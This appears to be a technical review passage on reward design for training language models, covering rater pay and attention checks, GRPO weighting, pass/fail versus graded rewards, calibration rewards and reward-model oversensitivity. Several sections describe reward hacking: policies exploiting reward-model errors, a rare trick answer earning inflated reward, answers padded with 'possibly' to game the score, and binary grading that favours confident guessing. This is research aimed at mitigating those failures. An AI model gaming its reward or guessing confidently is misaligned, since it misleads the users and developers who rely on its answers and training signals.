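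Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model. For routine work, they recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. If each rater judges 2,000 items, that gives 100 repeats per rater. About 50 are needed to tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses on a fifth of items. Their suggested minimum of 15 to 20 is enough to identify only much more careless raters.

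### Choices that raters do not recognise

Some developers ask raters to explain their choices, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that explanations show the choices were real. The study tested choice blindness, the tendency of people not to notice when an experimenter secretly swaps what they chose for what they rejected. People who had compared two unfamiliar texts failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps.

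This suggests that showing raters their old labels and asking whether they still agree would miss most recording errors. Asking them to judge the pair again, without showing the earlier choice, is a better test. The original choices behind the 91 per cent figure weren't necessarily arbitrary, because someone can compare two texts carefully, choose for a good reason and then forget which one they chose.

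### Experiments on raters' pay

The contracts in the earlier sections assume that raters respond to money. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested this in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (2011) by giving workers in an online labour market a content-analysis task under various social and financial incentives. Workers became more accurate when the scheme combined payment with a request to think about how other workers would respond. Most of the other schemes had weak effects. Task difficulty mattered considerably, and workers in India did worse than those in the United States under every scheme.

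On factual tasks like this one, thinking about what others would see may lead a worker to read more carefully. In preference rating, it risks leading people to report the popular opinion instead of their own, as peer prediction does.

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) found in a data annotation experiment that raters who could earn a bonus for accuracy were 3 per cent more accurate. Clear rules also improved accuracy, but both the bonus and the rules made the work slower.

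Opinion questions are closer to preference rating because they have no correct answer. Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the payment method from Weaver and Prelec's experiments. The planned sample was 700 participants from the United Kingdom, split equally among four groups. Participants rated seven statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In the main group, researchers told participants that an algorithm would reward truthful answers and that the highest scorers would receive a bonus.

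These participants' answers did not differ significantly from those of people paid only for finishing, although an earlier study with the same questions had found a difference. The experiment was large enough to detect a small effect but not a very small one. Weak evidence suggested that predicting others' answers, which the method requires, changed people's own answers independently of the payment. The null result is hard to interpret because people who were already honest would have had no reason to change their answers.

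Schoenegger and Verheyen also describe an earlier study in which 95 per cent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, passed a standard attention check, compared with 39 per cent of students. On an unfamiliar check, only 25.5 per cent of the workers and 2.2 per cent of the students passed. The unfamiliar check was evidently harder, but the large drop among workers also fits the worry that experienced raters learn to recognise the usual checks. A high pass rate may therefore reflect experience with checks as well as care.

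### What the rules reward

Several academic projects have published how they paid raters. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), people on Mechanical Turk judged language models' answers and their citations. The researchers aimed to pay $16 an hour, but paid per batch of tasks. A batch of five judgements that included checking citations paid $2.55, and a batch of seven that covered only usefulness and fluency paid $0.50. At the target wage, this allows about two minutes per longer judgement and 16 seconds per shorter one. A rater who worked twice as fast would earn $32 an hour. To discourage this, the researchers dropped people who failed spot checks or clicked through too quickly.

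*What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) set a lower bar. It recruited people through Prolific to identify paraphrases in news interviews, and withheld payment only if someone failed a comprehension check at the start or two attention checks in the same survey. This rule deters people from ignoring the questions altogether, but someone who easily passes the checks earns nothing extra for reading more carefully.

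*CRACKS* (2024) paid for consistency as well as quantity. Raters labelled 400 images of underground faults for a base rate of $0.12 per image, which rose towards the end to keep people from leaving. They also received $1 for every batch in which their consistency score exceeded a threshold, up to $20. Someone who finished the task earned between $71.20 and $91.20, so the bonuses could make up about a fifth of their pay.

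Dividing a bonus among many batches changes which raters it motivates. For example, the earlier $10 bonus for at least 45 consistent pairs out of 50 could become five $2 bonuses, each for at least nine consistent pairs out of ten.

| Effort level | Expected pay from one bonus | Expected pay from five bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $1.80 | $5.20 |
| 0.8 | $5.40 | $7.00 |
| 0.9 | $9.30 | $8.90 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

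With the single bonus, most of the reward comes from raising effort from 0.7 to 0.9. The five smaller bonuses spread the reward more evenly, because luck affects a short check more. Moving from 0.9 to full effort adds $1.10 instead of $0.70, and someone at 0.7 still earns a reasonable amount. Both schemes offer the same total and use the same number of repeated items.

These are the written rules of research projects. Commercial rating firms may set different prices, time limits and standards for removal, and a written rule does not show how strictly anyone enforces it.

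### Raters who use language models

Pay per task also gives raters a reason to let a language model do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used language models when producing text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants said they used them for open-ended questions. Disabling copy and paste, showing questions as images and asking people not to use a model all reduce the practice but don't end it.

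These figures concern written answers, and the share of people who ever use a model is not the same as the share of answers a model wrote. Choosing between two answers takes only a click, so a careless rater doesn't need a model. A model would appeal more to a rater who wants to pass quality checks without reading a thousand words. Written explanations such as those Wang and colleagues required are closer to the tasks in these studies, so they may be the easiest part of the work to give to a model.

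Copied judgements could also make a dataset look more reliable. Suppose careful raters split 80 to 20 on every comparison, so two of them agree 68 per cent of the time. If a third of raters instead copy the same model, and the model always picks the answer that most people prefer, agreement rises to 77 per cent. The raters would appear more reliable to the developer, although a third of the labels came from the model and the minority's preferences were less visible.

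### The effect of label noise on the trained model

The harm from careless labels depends on whether their errors are random. Suppose raters judge 80 per cent of comparisons carefully and either guess or pick the longer answer on the rest. With unlimited data and a reward model that can freely set the reward gap between any two answers, the better answer's lead is as follows.

| Careful people who prefer the better answer | Everyone careful | Rest guessed | Rest go to the longer answer, and the better one is shorter | Rest go to the longer answer, and the better one is longer |
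|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.58 | 1.66 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 1.15 | 3.18 |

Guessing by raters shrinks the largest reward gaps between answers by the greatest proportion. It never reverses the order of two answers, so a developer who tests only how often the reward model picks the better answer may not notice the problem. But the smaller gaps still push the policy less strongly against the KL penalty.

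Guessing also makes each label less informative, which matters when data are limited. If two answers are nearly equal, a label from a rater with effort level η carries η² times as much information as one from a careful rater. At η = 0.8 that is 64 per cent, so a developer needs about 56 per cent more labels to estimate the gap between them equally well. The loss is greater for clear comparisons. When careful raters split 95 to 5, a label from a rater at η = 0.8 carries only a quarter as much information as a careful rater's label.

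Raters who pick the longer answer distort the reward in a different way. In the first row of the table, 60 per cent of careful people prefer the shorter answer, but the longer one gets a higher reward.

There is less evidence from trained models. The earlier experiment on user feedback suggests that dropping inattentive users can improve the trained model, but it did not test whether a different payment would have produced better labels.

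No published experiment seems to vary how preference raters are paid and then measure the resulting model. Liu and colleagues calculate how raters should respond to a bonus, and Shaw and colleagues measured workers' actual responses, but neither group trained a model on the labels. To test how pay affects the model, a developer could randomly assign raters to fixed pay, a bonus or pay per passed check, and give every group the same comparisons and the same budget. The developer would then train a separate policy on each group's labels, starting from the same model, and have a new panel of careful raters compare the results without knowing which policy wrote which answer.

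The groups should have equal budgets because money spent on encouraging care could instead buy more labels. If a bonus raised effort from 0.8 to 1 and careless raters only guessed, it would be worth paying up to 56 per cent more per label on close comparisons. If careless raters favoured longer answers instead, no number of extra labels would make up for the lack of care.

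## How pass/fail reward distributes a model's learning

A policy learns only from differences in reward between the answers it gives, so unlike a rater, it can't choose which items deserve more care. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, those differences depend on how often the policy already passes. Most research on this effect uses mathematics, code and factual questions, whose answers a program can check. Some, but not all, of this research also applies to rewards learned from raters.

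### Comparing answers to the same prompt

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common algorithm for updating a policy from rewards. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt from the policy and uses their average reward as the expectation. Lambert notes that this saves the memory the second network would need, and that GRPO often uses far more answers per prompt.

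Each answer then gets a weight, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive weights more probable and answers with negative weights less probable. If a share p of the group passes, each passing answer has a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and each failing answer has a weight of −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Share that passes | Weight of each pass | Weight of each fail |
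|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.0 | −0.33 |
| 50% | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.0 |

A rare success therefore counts heavily, and so does a rare failure. But the group's effect on the policy also depends on how many answers have each weight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when k of G answers pass,

update = (√(k(G − k))/G) × (average direction of the passes − average direction of the fails)

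An answer's direction is the change in the policy's parameters that would make that answer more probable. The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight answers, it is 0.50 if four pass, 0.33 if one or seven pass, and zero if all or none pass.

### Groups that teach nothing

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, the rewards don't favour any answer over another, so only a KL penalty can still move the policy. For a group of G answers, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is now the policy's true pass rate on the prompt. About 85 per cent of groups of eight contain only failures when the pass rate is 2 per cent, and the same share contain only passes when it is 98 per cent.

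Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that the small language model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44 per cent would teach nothing with groups of eight, falling to 17 per cent with groups of 64. The model had solved about 11 per cent of the problems either every time or never, and under the formula these are useless at any group size. That is slightly too pessimistic, because a model that solves a problem one time in 50 has a 27 per cent chance of failing 64 times in a row.

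The DAPO algorithm discards groups whose answers all pass or all fail, and samples more prompts to replace them. Any remaining group of eight has at least one pass, so its measured pass rate is at least 12.5 per cent even if the true rate is 2 per cent. A pass then scores at most 0.875 above the group's average, when it should score 0.98 above the true average, so training undervalues rare successes. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of bias without removing it.

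Success can also stop a model from learning. When *Search-R3* (2025) trained a model to retrieve documents, most of the 16 answers in a group eventually earned the top reward for ranking. The paper added a continuous term to the reward to keep training from stalling.

### Should training divide by the spread?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Very easy and very hard prompts have a small spread of rewards, so dividing by it gives them extra weight. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), only subtracts the average reward. Apart from a constant factor, it is the same as an existing method, RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

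*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains the objection by saying that GRPO gives the most emphasis to prompts whose answers nearly all pass or nearly all fail. This is true of the odd answer out, which has a weight of 2.65 in a group split seven to one. But each of the other seven answers has a weight of only 0.38, and the update as a whole is still smaller than for an even split, although dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap.

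Each column of the following table is scaled so that the average update at a 50 per cent pass rate equals 100. The table assumes that passes and fails differ in direction by the same amount at every pass rate.

| Pass rate | Groups of eight that teach nothing | Update without division, groups of eight | Update with division, groups of eight | Update with division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
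| 50% | 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 36 | 45 | 60 |
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 8 | 11 | 28 |

With groups of eight, the division matters less than the objection suggests, because in most groups for very hard or very easy prompts, all eight answers get the same score and there is no difference to magnify. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick that used groups of eight and Big-Math's range of difficulty, prompts with pass rates below 10 or above 90 per cent accounted for 17 per cent of all updating with the division and 14 per cent without it. With very large groups, the division would raise their share to 25 per cent.

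Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on the developer's aim. Without division, training maximises the average pass rate, so a one-point gain counts equally on every prompt. With division and large groups, training maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, so raising a pass rate from 1 to 11 per cent counts 2.4 times as much as raising it from 45 to 55 per cent. This may suit a developer who wants progress on hard problems.

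In the same simulation, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 99 per cent with division by the standard deviation and 88 per cent without it. DAPO was faster than both but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation used no language model, and each of its 6,000 prompts had its own parameter, so learning on one could not affect another. Some of the gap between the two pass rates may also reflect step size. The standard deviation of binary rewards is never above 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update unless the developer lowers the learning rate.

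Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. Its wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. However, Dr. GRPO also removes a second division, by the length of the answer. With that division, a wrong answer that is twice as long receives half the penalty per token (a word or part of a word), so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. The experiment removed both divisions together, but the shorter answers probably come mainly from removing the division by length.

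### Reward models that barely separate the answers

A reward model trained on raters' comparisons gives almost every answer a slightly different score, so the answers in a group rarely all score the same. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which hides how small the differences are. If seven answers score 2.00 and the eighth scores 2.05, the eighth gets a weight of 2.65, the same as a single pass among eight would get. A pass/fail check would probably treat the eight answers alike and leave the policy unchanged, whereas the reward model moves it strongly towards an answer that may have scored higher by chance.

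Methods that do not divide keep small differences small, which can make learning slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's answers to a prompt. Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly, which does not measure how far apart the scores are.

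Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a bad one equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate, but the push towards the good answer is initially 40 times weaker under the first. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

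Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove that a very inaccurate reward model can train a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. If the inaccurate model scores one good answer far above all the others, and the policy already gives that answer sometimes, how it ranks the other answers hardly matters.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy using several reward models, all adjusted to the same overall scale. An existing reward model stood in for people's true preferences. These are four of the rewards they compared.

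| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Model trained on comparisons from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 59% |
| The true reward itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| The true ranking, with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

A reward model that ranked outputs in the same order as the true reward, but with smaller gaps between scores, raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. After longer training, the learned models' advantage faded, and the true reward could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

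After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance led to the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, those gains did not carry over to the true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies.

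This work is closer to preference training than the studies of mathematics are, although no human raters took part. It gives another reason to worry about raters who guess. Guessing shrinks the largest reward gaps most, so a developer cannot undo the damage by rescaling the rewards. The main experiment used RLOO, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold under GRPO. GRPO's division would restore the gaps within a prompt if they had shrunk evenly, but it would also magnify any noise.

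Developers can also choose training prompts by reward variance instead of pass rate. *ExGRPO* (2025) reuses past answers to prompts of medium difficulty. Rewards from a preference model have no pass rate, so for these it selects prompts with moderate reward variance, though its results for this version are preliminary.

### When guessing pays

A pass/fail cutoff also affects what a policy learns to do when it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

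Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who tunes a model to do well on these tests will favour guessing.

GRPO creates the same pressure directly. Suppose that half of a policy's answers to a question are guesses with a 10 per cent chance of being right, and the other half are "I don't know". The overall pass rate is 5 per cent, so passes have a weight of 4.36 and everything else has −0.23. A guess then has an average weight of

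0.1 × 4.36 + 0.9 × (−0.23) = +0.23

while "I don't know" always has −0.23. Training therefore makes guesses more common, although nine in ten are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
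|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a 75 per cent target as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The paper recommends stating the target openly because different penalties call for different behaviour. If the target isn't stated, only a model that is always right could be best under every penalty.

With human raters, whether guessing is rewarded depends on how well they check. Suppose they approve 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of admissions of ignorance. If they also approve half of the wrong answers because these sound plausible, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is approved 54 per cent of the time, more often than "I don't know". If they approve only one wrong answer in ten, the guess is approved 18 per cent of the time, and "I don't know" does better. A finer scale does not solve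 this by itself. In the one benchmark of the ten without binary grading, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, and Kalai and colleagues suspect that "I don't know" would score lower under its criteria than a fair answer containing invented facts.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the binary reward but ask the model to state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, with each answer. The reward is

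correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950.

| | Model states 90% confidence | Model states 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Answer is wrong | −0.81 | −0.01 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence q equal to p, and that reward is p². The model therefore still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This would not always hold if the logarithmic score from peer prediction replaced the Brier score. An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would then get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0.

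The squared form also changes how much reward the model gains from a given improvement in accuracy. Under the plain binary reward, raising the chance of being right by ten percentage points always adds 0.1 to the expected reward. When the reward also scores confidence and the model reports it honestly, going from 5 to 15 per cent adds only 0.02, while going from 85 to 95 per cent adds 0.18. However, the policy can now learn from a group of answers that are all wrong, because those stated with less confidence receive a higher reward.

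Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, once on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and once on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
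|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The model trained on HotpotQA with the binary reward was wrong 37 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what it would get by claiming complete confidence every time. On the other datasets, its calibration error had been 0.40 before training, and the binary reward made it worse. Asking this model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

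An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. The method also needs a reliable verdict on each answer. If the verdict were a rater's approval, the same formula would teach the model to predict approval. It would learn to state 80 per cent confidence in an answer that four in five raters like, even if the answer was false.

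### Partial credit

Rewarding partial success also reduces the number of groups from which the model learns nothing. A program that passes six of ten tests could earn 0.6 instead of 0. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues for such rewards in code generation because binary rewards are sparse on hard problems.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewarding the share of tests passed with rewarding only complete success, in controlled experiments across several base models and training algorithms. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave the policy more to learn from, but it did not reliably produce better final models. A program that passes more tests is not always closer to being correct, because it may handle the easy cases with a shortcut that can never handle the hard ones. The updates from partly correct programs in the same group can also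 cancel each other out.

In question answering, whether a graded reward works better than a pass/fail one depends on whether a nearly correct answer has any value. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice, once with a binary reward for matching the reference answer exactly and once with a graded reward for sharing words with it. It scored both versions by exact match, and their averages over five datasets were almost the same, at 48.0 per cent with the binary reward and 48.2 with the graded one. The graded reward did better on factual questions, raising accuracy from 21.1 to 22.9 per cent on one dataset, but worse on school mathematics and financial calculations. In those tasks, an answer can share most of its text with the right one and still be wrong by a digit or a minus sign.

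Partial credit is most natural for open-ended answers, which developers increasingly grade with rubrics. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last earns 0.7. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that this partial credit helps most early in training, when few answers are complete but some are clearly better than others.

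Judges can also grade each criterion by degree. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges that report the probability that an answer meets the criterion, which replaces the yes/no verdict in the formula. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared the two methods on one set of rubrics with equal weights. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, binary verdicts ranked 74 per cent of answer pairs correctly and probabilities 93 per cent. With a much larger judge, the figures were 91 and 97 per cent. Ties probably explain part of the difference, since binary verdicts give the same score to any two answers that meet the same number of criteria. These figures measure ranking accuracy, and more accurate ranking does not guarantee a better policy.

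Adding up points also treats every criterion, apart from its assigned weight, as equally good evidence of an answer's quality. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a statistical model from educational testing, related to the Rasch model that corrects for harsh raters. A criterion counts for more if it separates the policy's current strong answers from its weak ones, so a criterion that both meet equally often should have little influence. Averaged over four sets of rubrics, a policy trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

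Partial credit also gives a policy more ways to earn reward it does not deserve. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that simple sums ignore how criteria depend on one another. An answer might get the diagnosis wrong and still earn points for explaining the treatment clearly. *MetaRubric* (2026) examines whether judges still credit a criterion once the required evidence is removed from the answer. Under GRPO, even a small such mistake can have a large effect. If eight answers deserve 0.40 and one gets an extra 0.05 by mistake, that answer has a weight of 2.65, as in the reward-model example.

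Some evidence favours the coarser signal when rewards are learned from preferences. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained models for empathetic conversation with a reward model that estimated the probability that each answer was better than a reference answer. Converting that probability to a discrete reward gave better results than using it directly, and the policy took longer to start exploiting the reward model's errors. *Echo-N1* suggests that a discrete reward is harder to exploit because small increases in the score no longer raise the reward. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) similarly groups answers whose scores are too close to separate reliably. A discrete reward discards real information about partial success when a program checks the answer, but when the score comes from a reward model, some of what it discards is error.

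## How concentrated reward changes a model's answers

Training with a KL penalty has a best possible policy, and anyone who knows the rewards and the starting model can calculate it without running the training. At this optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no net gain, so r − β ln(p/p₀) must be the same for every answer. Here p₀ is an answer's starting probability, p its probability at the optimum, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Solving for p gives

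p = p₀ × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### More excellent answers and more poor ones

Suppose β is 0.2 and, of the starting model's answers to a prompt, 2 per cent are excellent, 18 per cent good and 80 per cent poor. If their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, the formula multiplies their shares by e⁵ ≈ 148, e⁴ ≈ 55 and 1. The products are 2.97, 9.83 and 0.80, and dividing each by the total gives the first row of this table.

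| Rewards for excellent, good and poor answers | Excellent | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded: 1, 0.8, 0 | 22% | 72% | 6% |
| Strict cutoff: 1, 0, 0 | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Lenient cutoff: 1, 1, 0 | 10% | 88% | 3% |

The strict cutoff produces more than three times as many excellent answers as the graded reward, but also more than three times as many poor ones. It gives good answers no reward, so they become less common at the same rate as poor ones, and the policy can improve only by giving more of the rare excellent answers.

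Average quality on the graded scale is almost the same under the graded reward (0.80) and the strict cutoff (0.79). The better choice depends on how people will use the model. Under the strict cutoff, someone who reads a single answer has a one in five chance of getting a poor one. Someone who asks for four answers and keeps the best gets at least one excellent answer 99.6 per cent of the time under the strict cutoff, compared with 63 per cent under the graded reward.

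The extra poor answers also depend on β. With β at 0.1, the strict cutoff gives 99.8 per cent excellent answers and 0.2 per cent poor ones. A fair comparison should also account for how far each policy has moved from the starting model. At β = 0.2, the KL divergence from that model is 2.4 under the strict cutoff and 1.4 under the graded reward. Lowering β to about 0.076 for the graded reward only would raise its divergence to 2.4 and give 61 per cent excellent answers, 39 per cent good ones and almost no poor ones.

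These are the shares at the optimum, which training may never reach if few groups of sampled answers contain an excellent one.

### Equally good answers with different scores

Under the lenient cutoff, excellent answers start out one-ninth as common as good ones and stay that way for any β. This follows from dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another:

p(a)/p(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

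Two answers that earn the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities, but even a slight difference in reward can change that ratio enormously. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³.

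This is a problem for reward models, which almost never give two answers exactly the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* gives the example of a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Any singles or doubles champion is a correct answer, but one widely used reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the doubles champion Robert Farah −19.3. Even with β = 1, that gap would multiply the odds of naming Djokovic instead of Farah by 66 million. The model also scored Farah slightly below Jack Sock, who did not win that year.

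The paper calls this fault oversensitivity, and proposes two measures to replace the usual accuracy figure:

- Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the better answer scores higher by more than a chosen tolerance.
- Specificity is the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by no more than that tolerance.

A reward model can rank every unequal pair of answers correctly and still have low specificity, meaning that it treats few equally good pairs as equal. Suppose that answers come in whole-number grades of quality, and that the model's scores are off by up to half a grade in either direction. A better answer then always scores higher. But if scores within a tenth of a grade count as equal, only 19 per cent of equally good pairs are treated as equal. A larger tolerance raises specificity but misses some real differences, and the average of specificity and the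 share of real differences detected never exceeds 83 per cent. If there are only two grades, sorting answers by a cutoff halfway between them scores 100 per cent on both measures.

Nobody knows where to put that cutoff for a real reward model, so the paper estimates how uncertain each score is. The reward model scores each answer several times, with a random 2 per cent of its network switched off each time. If an answer's scores vary widely, its score is uncertain. The software then groups answers so that every pair in a group is sufficiently likely to have scores within a set distance of each other. The lowest-scoring group gets the smallest whole-number reward, and each higher group gets one more than the group below it.

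Under the settings for the Wimbledon reward model, two answers can share a group only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that their scores lie within ten points. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the scores must be less than about 7.6 points apart. The method would therefore not group Djokovic with Farah, but it could group Farah with Sock. Grouping can remove small differences between equally good answers, but it cannot correct large errors in the ranking.

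On test prompts with several right answers, grouping raised the average of specificity and discriminative ability for all four reward models tested, by 1.5 to 11.4 percentage points. For the model with the largest gain, specificity rose from 41 to 79 per cent while discriminative ability fell from 97 to 83 per cent. But grouping lowered all four models' scores on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, in one case from 83 to 35 per cent. That measure requires every right answer to score above every wrong one, so a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the prompt.

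The effect on trained policies is a better test. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with each reward model, at two strengths of KL penalty, and tested it on three datasets. These are its accuracies on one of them, MATH, a set of mathematics problems on which it scored 47.2 per cent before this training.

| Reward model | Original scores, β = 0.01 | Grouped, β = 0.01 | Original scores, β = 0.05 | Grouped, β = 0.05 |
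|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Grouping helped most where training on the original scores had made the policy worse, but even grouped ArmoRM scores left the policy worse than before training. Grouping seems more useful for preventing damage than for improving results that are already good.

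Across all three datasets, the paper reports ten clear improvements in 24 comparisons and no significant losses, but each figure averages only three runs. The fall from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent doesn't count as significant because one of the three runs failed badly and made the spread very large. Every policy also started from the same language model and was trained with GRPO.

These results qualify Razin and colleagues' finding that a policy learns faster when its reward model's scores vary more. Variation helps when it separates good answers from bad ones, but score differences between equally good answers train the policy to make irrelevant distinctions.

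### Flattening high rewards

A reward model's highest scores are often its least reliable, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the model overrates. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that earns a reward of 3, while an excellent answer earns 1. In the earlier example with graded rewards and β = 0.2, the optimal policy would use the trick 96 per cent of the time. If the developer capped all rewards at 1, that share would fall to 0.1 per cent.

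A hard cap treats all answers above it alike. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a gradual version, which compares the answer with several reference answers to the same prompt and averages

σ(reward of the answer − reward of the reference)

The reward is the reward model's prediction of how often the answer would beat a reference. An answer that leads a single reference by 2 earns 0.88, one that leads by 4 earns 0.98, and one that leads by 6 earns 0.998. Going from a tie to a lead of 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while going from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016. A policy that already beats the references therefore gains little from raising its score further, whether by real improvement or by a trick.

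*Discretizing Reward Models* compares grouping with clipping, which cuts off the most extreme fifth of scores. The researchers trained reward models on pairs of answers. In most pairs, the preferred answer was the one that followed instructions correctly. In the other 10 or 20 per cent, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one used words such as "possibly" and "maybe". When these pairs made up 20 per cent, a policy trained on the original scores first became better at following instructions, then worse as it filled its answers with "possibly". One answer to a riddle was "a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino". Grouping reduced this hedging and preserved the policy's accuracy.

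Clipping worked well with 10 per cent of such comparisons but failed badly with 20 per cent. The researchers suggest that when hedging carries more weight, clipping may remove the reward for correctness instead. This is plausible because once correct answers reach the cap, hedging can still raise the reward for other answers.

The paper also tested rewarding every answer that scored above the median for its prompt. The average of discriminative ability and specificity was then 62 to 64 per cent for the four reward models, worse than with the original scores. A median cutoff passes about half the answers, however many are right.

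### Loss of variety

Many prompts have thousands of acceptable answers, but a trained model may keep giving the same few, a problem called mode collapse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for a choice among equally likely options, the models gave the same one more than 94 per cent of the time.

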